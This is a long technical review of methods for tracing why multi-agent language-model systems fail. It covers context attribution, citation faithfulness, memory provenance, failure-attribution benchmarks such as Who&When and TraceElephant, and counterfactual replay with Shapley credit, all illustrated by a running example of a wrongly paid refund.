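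Leave-one-out needs one extra run per source, which gets expensive for long contexts. ContextCite instead removes random sets of sources and fits a linear model to the results. Each set is a list v of ones and zeros, where v_j = 1 keeps source j and v_j = 0 removes it. If p(v) is the probability of the original answer with that set, the model is:

```
log( p(v) / (1 − p(v)) )  ≈  b + w_1·v_1 + w_2·v_2 + … + w_d·v_d
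```

The left side is the log-odds of the answer. It can take any value, whereas a probability is stuck between 0 and 1, so it suits a linear model better. The weight w_j is the score for source j. The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

```
Σ_i ( log-odds_i − b − Σ_j w_j·v_ij )²  +  λ·Σ_j |w_j|
```

The penalty sets most weights to zero, which is reasonable because an answer usually depends on only a few sources. It also reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random removals for a context of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in other ways, such as running the removals on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less its scores match those of the original.

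Removing text can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to what the text says, such as shortening the context. Someone testing the superseded page should therefore also do a separate run that removes only an unrelated page of similar length, and compare the two results. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), removing the correct answer from a model's context lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, by 37 to 65 points. Removing other text of the same length lowered it by at most 13.

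Like other feature-attribution scores, these apply to one model call, so the superseded page has to be tested separately, on the subagent's call. Each test requires the call's full context and the probabilities the model assigns, which some providers don't offer.

### When either of two sources would have been enough

Suppose that the memory note had said "Approve refund requests from this customer", and that the orchestrator had read the superseded page itself. Leave out the checker, and suppose that either the page or the note would have persuaded the orchestrator to pay. The probabilities might look like this:

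| Page | Note | Probability of paying | Log-odds | Log-odds from the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.98 | 3.89 | 5.84 |
| Present | Removed | 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.95 |
| Removed | Present | 0.98 | 3.89 | 1.95 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.02 | −3.89 | −1.95 |

Leave-one-out gives the page a score of log 0.98 − log 0.98 = 0, and the note gets 0 for the same reason. An investigator who trusted these scores would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both cuts the probability of paying from 98% to 2%. Wang and colleagues define Depend-on by a similar one-item-at-a-time test, so a graph built strictly by that test would show the payment depending on neither source.

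The linear model does better because some of its runs remove both sources. With all four combinations equally common and no penalty, each weight is the average log-odds with the source present minus the average with it removed:

```
w_page = (3.89 + 3.89)/2 − (3.89 − 3.89)/2 = 3.89
```

The note also gets 3.89, so the two share the credit equally. With only two sources, these weights equal the Shapley values. But the weights alone don't show that either source would have been enough, because two sources that each made a separate contribution could get the same weights.

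The last column of the table shows that the linear model's predictions are off by 1.95 in every row. A fit this poor suggests that the sources interact, and a run with both removed would confirm it. This matters to the retailer because the next refund would still go out if it removed the old page but left the note.

### How often citations are unfaithful

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested whether adding a few matching words to a passage can make a model cite it. A model answered questions from five retrieved passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers copied four words from a sentence in the answer, added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

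In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the summary, even though the article was still there.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on web text. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement.

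Khan and Bhuyan also show how easily such a test can mislead. In one variant, they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted whether the passage appeared anywhere among the new citations. It did in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them, so the high rate was not evidence that the planted words had attracted citations.

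Their main figures measure how often a citation follows planted words, so they don't show that one citation in eight is unfaithful in ordinary use. A citation may be post-rationalized even if it doesn't move. Some moves may also be defensible, since the altered passage now contains some of the answer's wording, but the researchers didn't check by hand how often this is the case. The model is also small and old by late-2026 standards. The experiment does show that a citation can change while the answer and the real evidence stay the same, so a citation alone is weak evidence that the cited document influenced the answer.

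Citations can also leave out things that mattered. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, studied agents that explore a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relationships between them. The agents typically visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two. The researchers then changed the graph and had each agent answer again. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 25:

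| Change to the graph | Standard agent | Agent that must submit evidence first | Agent that may cite only what it visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Random uncited material removed | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| Everything except cited entities removed | 17 | 7 | 6 |

The cited entities clearly mattered, since removing them hurt performance far more than removing other material. The evidence that uncited material mattered is weaker. The standard agent gave two fewer correct answers when the entities it had visited but not cited were removed, and two more after a random removal, so a change of that size could be chance. The last row is stronger evidence for the two restricted agents, which lost about two-thirds of their correct answers when they had only the entities they had cited. They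 may have needed the other entities to navigate the graph, and a list of citations doesn't show that kind of influence.

When several agents pass text along, any handover can introduce a citation error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces these errors in systems that search the web and write long reports. The method starts with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support, and checks it against the inputs of the agent that wrote it. The agent may have made one of four errors: the inputs don't support the sentence, the sentence relies on input that had no citation, the sentence has no citation itself, or its citations are incomplete. If the agent made none of these errors, the method follows the supporting text back to the agent that wrote it, and repeats the check until it finds an error or reaches an original document.

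In Nvidia's AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator made errors in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher subagents. The method may partly explain this, because it works backwards and stops at the first error. If the orchestrator relies on an uncited note, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator, even if a subagent should have cited its source. On 50 sentences, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 76% of the time.

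Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes separately. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% when the orchestrator was given extracts from the sources instead of the subagents' notes, and to 69.6% when it was told not to use uncited information. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so these gains are only suggestive.

The method would not flag the refund, because the superseded page supports the subagent's statement and the statement would pass the first check. Any method that tests support while assuming that the original documents are right has this limit.

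### Following a memory from one session to another

A provenance graph usually covers one run, but that run may use a memory from a conversation months earlier. The earlier conversation has its own trace ID, so nothing in the later run's trace leads back to it unless the memory store kept a link. For each memory a system writes, Wang and colleagues recommend recording the source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the text was transformed, and any later revisions. Each time the system reads a memory, they recommend recording the query that retrieved it, whether it was still valid, and what it affected.

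The note in the variant, "Approve refund requests from this customer", might have come about like this:

1. In March, a supervisor writes: "Approve this one outside the policy. The courier lost the parcel."
2. A model summarizes the conversation and stores "Supervisor approved a refund outside the policy."
3. In June, an automatic clean-up merges this with a second note, "Long-standing customer, treat requests favourably", and writes the version that the orchestrator reads in November.

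The summary left out the reason for the exception and that it applied to one parcel. The merge did not record which part came from the supervisor and which from the other note, and it would also have hidden any disagreement between them. If the clean-up overwrote the old notes, nobody can recover them from the store.

With full lineage, the investigator can follow Derive links from the November note to the supervisor's message. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, derivation carries through a chain, so if the first summary derived from the message and the merged note derived from the summary, the merged note also derived from the message. Support doesn't carry through the chain. The supervisor's message supports the first summary, but it doesn't justify approving every future request.

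A text search is a poor substitute for these links. The November note shares only the words "approve" and "this" with the supervisor's message, and another paraphrase might share no words with it. Once the retailer knows that the note is wrong, it can also follow the links forwards to find other notes and refunds that were based on the note and may need correcting.

Current memory systems offer only part of this. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, all of them could at least partly track what they wrote and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts between memories or checked memories against evidence. Separate tools that track the flow of information do both better, but they mostly show how the current run used a memory, not the memory's history. A retailer that wants that history would probably have to record it itself by saving the trace and span IDs with each note, linking merged notes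 to their sources, and keeping the old versions.

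## Finding the responsible agent and step by reading the trace

A provenance graph can show that the superseded page, the subagent's report and the checker's approval all contributed to the $480 payment. To prevent another wrong refund, a developer also needs to know which of these steps to fix. Failure attribution means naming the component and step responsible for a failed run. Engineers can do this by reading the trace themselves, but that takes a long time, so researchers have been trying to get language models to do it.

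### What counts as the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much of the later work uses:

1. Let τ be a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeded.
2. Pick a mistake (i, t), meaning that component i did something wrong at step t.
3. Replace that action with a correct one. Keep the earlier steps as they were, and let the later ones change. Call the result τ^(i,t).
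4. The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the corrected run succeeds.

A run can contain several decisive errors, in which case the earliest one is the answer:

```
C(τ) = { (i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0 }
(i*, t*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t
```

Zhang and colleagues call the earliest decisive error the principal cause of the failure, but they don't argue for this choice.

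The third step of the definition is ambiguous. The paper says that later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake too, so a harmless early slip could count as decisive. If the orchestrator had misspelt the customer's name at step 1, correcting the spelling and everything after it would also stop the refund. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. That reading seems more sensible, but the answer then depends on what the system would have done next, which a trace doesn't record.

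### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of the runs, 126 have at most ten steps and come from systems that a program assembled. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks are real-world questions that need web searches, files and other tools.

Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and discussed those until everyone agreed. Several agents often made mistakes in the same run, and deciding which mistake was serious enough to blame was partly subjective.

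The researchers then used GPT-4o as a judge in three ways:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

Reading the whole trace at once was the best method for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was best for finding the responsible step, with 14.2%. Both figures average results from short and long runs, with and without access to the correct answer to the task. On the short runs, reading all at once found the right step about 13% of the time, below the 19% expected from guessing. On the longest runs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the step.

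The judges did better in aggregate. In Magentic-One, the experts attributed the most failures to the web-browsing agent, and so did each of the three methods. A retailer with a thousand wrong refunds might use a judge like this to decide which component to work on first, even if it shouldn't trust the judge's account of any one refund.

### TraceElephant

Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers could not reliably find the responsible step from such logs for at least 21% of Who&When's failures. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, also includes each step's full input and the system's configuration and code. It has 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, 91 from Magentic-One, and 44 from SWE-Agent,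 a single agent that edits code. SWE-Agent's planning, orchestration and tool-use modules count as components.

TraceElephant also defines the responsible step differently, as the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An earlier mistake doesn't count if a later component has the job of catching it. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier that should detect invented facts lets it through two steps later, the responsible step is the verifier's.

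The paper's formula differs slightly from the wording about jobs. It defines the responsible step as the smallest t after which every feasible continuation of the run fails, and it doesn't mention anyone's job. In the refund run, the orchestrator could presumably have declined to pay even after the checker approved, so by the formula failure became inevitable only with the payment at step 6. The verifier example fits the wording about jobs better, so "the TraceElephant rule" below means that wording.

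Three experienced developers labelled the failures. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So even with complete traces and a shared rule, they disagreed fairly often about the step. (The paper also says that it divided the runs among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs had more than one independent label.)

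The best method that only read the trace gave GPT-4o tools for looking up the input and output of any step. With the correct answer to the task available, it found the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The researchers then removed parts of the trace:

| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
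|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata (such as agents' prompts and the system's design) | 57% | 23% |
| Without each step's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper's headline 76% improvement in step accuracy is a relative gain, from 17% to 30%. The effect is still large and is a good reason to pay for storing full inputs.

Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The judge identified the right step in only 8% of failures that began early in a run, compared with 52% of those that began late. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors may not show until later work fails. The retrieval error in the refund run was also early, at step 2 of 6.

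Re-running the system helped only slightly. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, and the software replayed the run to each one, changed that step's input and continued. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more failures traced to the correct step, and agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. The method observed only the next three steps and never checked whether the whole task succeeded, so this result is only weak evidence of how well a full re-run would work.

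### Why the two rules name different steps

The refund run contains at least two decisive errors, because correcting either the retrieval of the old page or the missed check would presumably have stopped the payment. The Who&When rule selects the policy subagent at step 2, because its error came first. The TraceElephant rule selects the checker at step 5, because the checker was supposed to confirm that the page was current, and the refund could still have been prevented until it failed to do so.

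Even a judge that predicted exactly how the run would have gone after any correction could not settle this. It would find that fixing either step would have stopped the refund. That is consistent with both rules, which differ over which step to call responsible.

This disagreement is about responsibility. Suppose the checker had been told only to make sure the report was polite, and had approved it. The messages between components and the payment could all be the same, but the answer under the TraceElephant rule would move back to step 2, because no later component had the job of catching the error. The answer therefore depends on how the retailer divided up the work as well as on what caused what.

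This also caps benchmark scores. Suppose 20 out of 100 failures involve a component that missed an error it was supposed to catch, and the rules agree on the other 80. A judge that applied the Who&When rule perfectly would then score only 80% against TraceElephant's labels.

Experts who have no rule to follow disagree even more. For MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 runs, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step they thought helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect a system to search the web first, while another would accept it starting with code.

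The researchers conclude that several attributions can be valid at once, which seems right. They also argue that earlier scores were low because the benchmarks accept only one answer, not because the models were weak. The evidence for that is weaker, because they mostly tested models newer than GPT-4o and scored how well a model ranked the suspect steps, which is more forgiving than asking for one exact step.

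Developers of attribution tools also build these choices into their prompts, where a user may never see them. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), a judge that rereads a trace can change its answer only to an earlier cause. A prompt in *LiveGeo* (2026) instead asks for the cause with the most direct evidence and includes the instruction "do not automatically select the earliest error". Two tools could therefore identify the same events in the refund run and still report different causes.

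For a developer, the most useful report would probably list every step whose correction would have stopped the refund, and the error at each. Better retrieval at step 2 would avoid this outdated page, while a better checker might also catch the next one. An auditor checking whether the retailer's controls worked will care more about step 5. Neither rule is meant to decide which people are accountable for the payment.

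Both rules also assume that the fault lies with a component that acted during the run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes "the wrong causal unit", and that blaming the first or last agent involved in the failure can lead people to fix the wrong thing. The old page left in the search index may be such a case. If nothing on the page showed its status, rewriting the subagent's prompt would waste time.

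### How newer methods work and score

The table compares several methods on Who&When. Where a paper gives separate scores for short and long runs, the table shows their average, weighted by the number of runs. The tests differ in some details, so small gaps between rows mean little.

| Method | Language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 52% | 10% |
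| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 28% | 13% |
| Error-propagation modelling | GPT-4o | 69% | 45% |
| Simple prompting of a newer model | Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 46% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72% | 53% |
| ASCon alone | None as judge | 46% | 20% |
| ASCon's scores given to a judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 43% |

Error-propagation modelling is the method of Liao and colleagues, and works backwards from the visible failure:

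1. A model reads the original request and writes down what success would require.
2. It finds the step where the failure became visible, such as the final answer.
3. It traces back through the steps whose information fed that one. Then it goes forward again, marking where an error entered, and where later steps passed it on, altered it or corrected it.
4. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
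5. It shortlists up to four steps and judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

The last stage doesn't rerun anything, so the verdict is still a model's judgment. Both halves of the search contribute to accuracy. Removing the search for loops, for example, lowered step accuracy on the short runs from 50.0% to 33.3%.

In the refund case, the method would trace the payment back through the approval and the report to the old page. It usually treats a later step that repeats an error as only passing it on, unless that step makes "a consequential control decision". The checker's approval arguably was such a decision, so steps 2 and 5 could both reach the shortlist. The last stage then favours the step that introduced the error, as the Who&When rule does.

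Much of the improvement since 2025 may come from better models. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent models without any special method. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as GPT-4o did with error-propagation modelling. The percentages imply that this test used only about half of the benchmark, including 28 long runs, so its ranking of the models is not very reliable.

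*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first builds a graph of which steps used which earlier content. A model then picks out suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and how later steps used it, and decides which correction would have made the run succeed. In one case, a system had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. A web agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table included the sixth film, *Demon Slayer*, but the assistant had left it out. DeFA therefore attributed the error to step 16, as the experts had. If the film had been missing from the table, the same wrong answer would have been traced to step 12.

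*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained on labelled failures. The network turns the text of each step into a vector and adds information from the steps before and after. It keeps the two kinds of information separate because earlier steps help show whether an action was wrong, while later steps show what the action led to. It also adds a summary of how the same agent behaved elsewhere in the run. It then gives every agent and every step a probability of being at fault, and picks the agent and the step with the highest probabilities.

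ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of 790 test runs from TracerTraj, the collection it was trained on, and the right step in 63.3%. On Who&When, without further training, these rates fell to 45.7% and 20.1%. ASCon seems more useful as a source of hints for another model. Adding its probabilities to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's input raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

Every method in the table names one agent and one step. A second version of ASCon can name several faulty agents and the type of failure for each. On the Aegis benchmark, its F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, was 86.5% for the agents alone and 31.8% for matching agents with failure types. High F1 scores for sets of agents need careful interpretation, because a method can earn partial credit without working out which agents are at fault. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*,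 Xu and Gao (2026) found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on the same benchmark, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of runs, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

A list of faulty agents also doesn't show how their faults combined. It could be the same whether the failure needed both faults, as the refund did, or either would have been enough, as with the old page and the note saying to approve refunds. Independent faults that converge at one step also mislead methods that look for a single cause. In the error analysis for *AgentEval* (2026), 41% of the wrong attributions involved such faults.

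A simpler way to get several answers is to ask more than once and rank the steps by how many votes each receives. On MP-Bench, combinations of three models from different families mostly ranked the suspected steps better than one model that answered three times.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Expert labels are slow to produce, so some newer benchmarks use planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes one of these, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Its labels have causal backing that those in Who&When lack, because the inserted error turned success into failure. But if a checker overlooks a planted error, there is still a case for naming either the step with the error or the step that missed it, so the benchmark doesn't settle which rule to use.

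Scores tend to be much higher on planted errors. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, where the errors are planted, and in 52.7% of runs from Who&When. When the same model read the whole trace at once, it scored 69.7% on the planted errors and 17.9% on Who&When. Many of its wrong answers on Who&When were one step off, but if such answers count as correct on both datasets, it still scores 80.0% on the planted errors and only 46.7% on Who&When.

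The wording of the planted errors may be enough to identify them. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words in each step and tested it on ALFAgent, one of the systems in Who&When Pro. The classifier picked the planted error in all 311 runs, even though it scored each step without seeing the others and so could not detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent claiming to hold a book it had never found.

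Larger models can learn such shortcuts too. In ALFAgent's traces, the agent's written reasoning almost always stops at the planted error because of how the creators resumed the run. Judges trained on these labels reached at least 99.7% accuracy. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while untrained judges' accuracy fell by at most 9.

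On AFTraj, a benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a similar word classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A retailer's failures are natural, so the scores of around 50% on Who&When are a better guide for it than the 80% on planted errors. Scores on long runs will probably be lower.

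### Saying what kind of failure it was

A developer also needs to know what type of mistake a step contained. The best-known list for multi-agent systems is MAST. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST identifies 14 failure modes from more than 1,600 traces, which Deng and colleagues summarize as failures of design, coordination and verification. The checker's approval would be a verification failure. MAST classifies whole runs, so it does not identify the step at fault. TRAIL combines its own list of error types with traces in which people have marked the errors.

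For the superseded page, *TRACE* (2026) has more specific categories, including stale content in a knowledge base, missing content, and failed retrieval. It also distinguishes faults in which wrong information is present from faults in which the right information is absent, which affects the repair. If the index holds both versions of the policy, somebody should remove the old one, but if it holds only the old one, removing it would leave the subagent with no policy.

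*VerifyMAS* (2026) reports that models generally detect explicit contradictions, such as an incorrect verification, more easily than incomplete reasoning or missing coordination. On a subset of TRAIL, its best version had an F1 score of 51.9% for error types alone, and 21.4% when it also had to match each error to the right agent.

The evidence is mixed on whether the type of error or the failing step is easier to find. On the planted errors, DeFA named the right step in 80.3% of runs but the right type in only 41.0%, probably because planted errors are easy to locate and the benchmark divides them into many types. *VERSE* (2026) re-executed recorded runs and found that reading a trace identified the type of failure far more reliably than the failing step. It concluded that finding the step requires running the system again.

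## Testing a suspected cause by running the system again

In the trace of the refund run, the two main suspects are the document search at step 2, which returned the superseded page, and the checker at step 5, which missed the error. A developer can test them with counterfactual replay, which means changing or redrawing one step of the recorded run, letting the system continue from there, and seeing whether it still pays the $480. Redrawing a step means having the same model produce it again from the same input. Model output is usually partly random, so the second attempt may differ from the first, and a single replay is weak evidence.

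### A run as a causal model

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents an open-source tool (CAR for short) that treats a run as a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with a rule for how each one arises from earlier variables and chance. Shah writes a run as:

```
τ = [ s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y ]
```

The model draws each action from a probability distribution, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), where sₖ is everything in its context at that point. After each action, a tool returns a result oₖ. A user-supplied function gives the outcome a score y.

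CAR can intervene on a step in five ways:

- `do_resample` redraws the action from the same model and the same input.
- `do_action` forces a particular action, such as a refusal by the checker.
- `do_observation` replaces a tool's result, for instance by swapping in the current policy page.
- `do_context` edits the history the model receives, for instance by deleting the note about email.
- `do_policy` switches to a different model from that step onwards.

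After any of these, the agent makes all its later decisions again. CAR runs this continuation many times and reports how often the outcome was bad, with a confidence interval. It relies mainly on `do_resample`, which doesn't require anyone to decide what the correct action would have been.

### The refund in numbers

Suppose the wrong refund goes out only if the search at step 2 returns the old page and the checker at step 5 misses it. Each of these errors happens 30% of the time when its step is run again, and no other step affects the refund.

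Redrawing step 2 also redraws everything after it, including the checker, so the refund goes out in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of continuations. The refund went out in the recorded run, which counts as 100%, so the effect of step 2 is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Redrawing step 5 leaves the old page in place, so only the checker can stop the refund. The refund then goes out 30% of the time, for an effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

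| Step redrawn, with everything after it | Wrong refunds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator delegates | 9% | 0.91 |
| 2. Search returns a page | 9% | 0.91 |
| 3. Subagent reports | 30% | 0.70 |
| 4. Orchestrator reads the note | 30% | 0.70 |
| 5. Checker approves | 30% | 0.70 |
| 6. Orchestrator pays | 100% | 0 |

The size of an effect can't identify the step at fault. Step 1, the delegation, scores as high as step 2 even though nothing was wrong with it, because redrawing it also reruns the search and the checker, which may then produce correct results. Steps 3 and 4 score 0.70 because redrawing either one also reruns the checker.

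Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero. In the refund run, this is step 5, because once the checker has approved, deciding again no longer prevents the payment. The Who&When rule would pick step 2, the earlier error.

The step that the commitment rule picks can depend on how many continuations the developer runs. With 20 per step, they might get 2 wrong refunds after redrawing step 2 and 6 after redrawing step 5. The 95% intervals would be about 3% to 30% and 15% to 52%, so the developer could tell that both steps have an effect but not which effect is larger. If the orchestrator also declines to pay 5% of the time even after an approval, the developer would probably miss this with 20 continuations, and the rule would pick step 5. With 1,000, they would detect it, and the rule would pick step 6. The sizes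 of the effects are therefore worth reporting along with the chosen step.

The differences between neighbouring rows show how much each step adds to the rate of wrong refunds. Keeping the old page in place, instead of redrawing it, raises the rate from 9% to 30%. Keeping the approval in place as well raises it to 100%. The other steps do not raise the rate.

### Dividing the effect between two steps

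This split of 0.21 and 0.70 favours the checker only because the calculation fixes the search first. If it fixed the checker's error first, the two numbers would swap. The Shapley value averages over both orders. Let v be the rate of wrong refunds when some steps keep their recorded actions and the system redraws the rest:

```
v(neither step kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
v(only step 2 kept)  = 0.30
v(only step 5 kept)  = 0.30
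v(both kept)         = 1.00

Shapley value of step 2 = ½ [ (0.30 − 0.09) + (1.00 − 0.30) ] = 0.455
```

Step 5 also gets 0.455, and the other steps get zero. The values add up to 0.91, the whole difference between the recorded run and one with every step redrawn. Testing each step in only one setting doesn't give this total. The effects are 0.70 each, or 1.40 in total, when the other error is held in place, and 0.21 each, or 0.42 in total, when the other step is redrawn.

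An exact calculation would require measuring 64 combinations for the six steps of the refund run and over a trillion for a run of 40 steps, so CAR estimates the values by Monte Carlo sampling. It puts the steps in a random order, fixes them at their recorded actions one at a time, and measures how much fixing each step raises the rate of bad outcomes. It then averages over many orders, pairing each with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops at a preset budget. If the same combination comes up twice, CAR measures it again, because reusing the first result would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

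Shah tested both methods on synthetic causal models with known correct answers. In a three-step model with a pivotal middle step, the commitment rule picked that step. In another model, the outcome was bad only if two of the three steps both failed. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third. Their total was 0.909, close to the exact answer of 0.91, as in the refund example. These results are good evidence that the calculation works, but the tests didn't use real failures. The paper's example of a support agent tricked into issuing a refund uses simulated tools and is only an illustration.

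With real agents, keeping step 5 while redrawing step 2 can create a contradiction that these models leave out. CAR has to insert the recorded approval into a run where the search may have found the current page. The orchestrator could then receive a report that the policy forbids the refund, followed by an approval that assumes the policy allows it. We can learn little about the original run from how the orchestrator reacts to that contradiction.

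*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) avoids this. It gives the steps under test new actions, and every other step keeps its recorded action unless its input changes, in which case the agent decides again. The old approval therefore stays only if the checker receives the same input. This also solves the problem with step 1, because if the orchestrator delegates in the same way again, the recorded run continues unchanged and step 1 has no effect. The Shapley values for steps 2 and 5 are still 0.455 each.

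A language model rarely writes the same message twice, so a developer would have to decide which differences to ignore. Two delegations might count as the same if they have the same customer, order and amount.

Li and colleagues also get more out of each simulation by using it to update every step's value. They pair each combination with its opposite and mostly sample combinations that redraw very few steps or nearly all of them, since these have the most weight in the Shapley formula.

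The results also depend on the baseline, the behaviour that replaces a recorded action. In a small grid game, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random moves, every step got similar credit, but when it was an agent that already knew the shortest route, the steps after the door got almost none. In the refund example, comparing the checker with another attempt by the same checker would give a different value from comparing it with a more careful checker. The experiments covered only small reinforcement-learning tasks, so the method's benefit for language-model agents is unproven.

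### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

Redrawing can't reveal an error the system makes every time. If the old page comes first for any query the subagent might write, redrawing step 2 always returns it, and the Shapley value of step 2 falls to zero even though the current page would have prevented the refund. For a suspected fault like this, the better test is to use `do_observation` to replace the old page with the current one.

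In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used substitution to label failures automatically. A DeepSeek-R1 model, given the correct answer to the task, proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the system continued from the corrected step. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled as responsible for the failure. They also planted errors in successful runs. Together, these methods produced TracerTraj, a collection of more than 2,000 labelled failures, which they used to train an eight-billion-parameter model to find the responsible step by reading a trace.

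On Who&When, with the correct answers available, the trained model found the right step in 42.9% of short runs and 20.7% of long ones. The base model scored 4.0% and 1.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.7% and 17.2%. Without the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better on the short runs. These scores measure how well the model reads traces, so they are only indirect evidence that the replay labels are correct.

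The labels could well be wrong when later steps are random. The published algorithm tries each correction once and stops at the first success. In the refund run, it would start by rewriting the delegation at step 1 and rerunning every later step. The refund would then fail to go out 91% of the time, so the algorithm would usually blame step 1.

A control run can prevent this mistake. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare two sets of continuations from the same point, one with the corrected action and one with the agent's original action:

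```
effect of a correction = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action
```

For step 1 of the refund run, 9% of refunds are wrong either way, so the effect is zero. For step 2, 30% of refunds are wrong with the old page and none are wrong with the current page, so the effect is 0.30. For step 5, a wrong refund always follows the recorded approval and never follows a refusal, so the effect is 1.

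The test used a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds and handled product recalls. Of the 62 failures, 37 came from tasks with an outdated policy among the documents. Thirteen models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action per run. Corrections from the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, so without a control, a useless correction could look quite effective.

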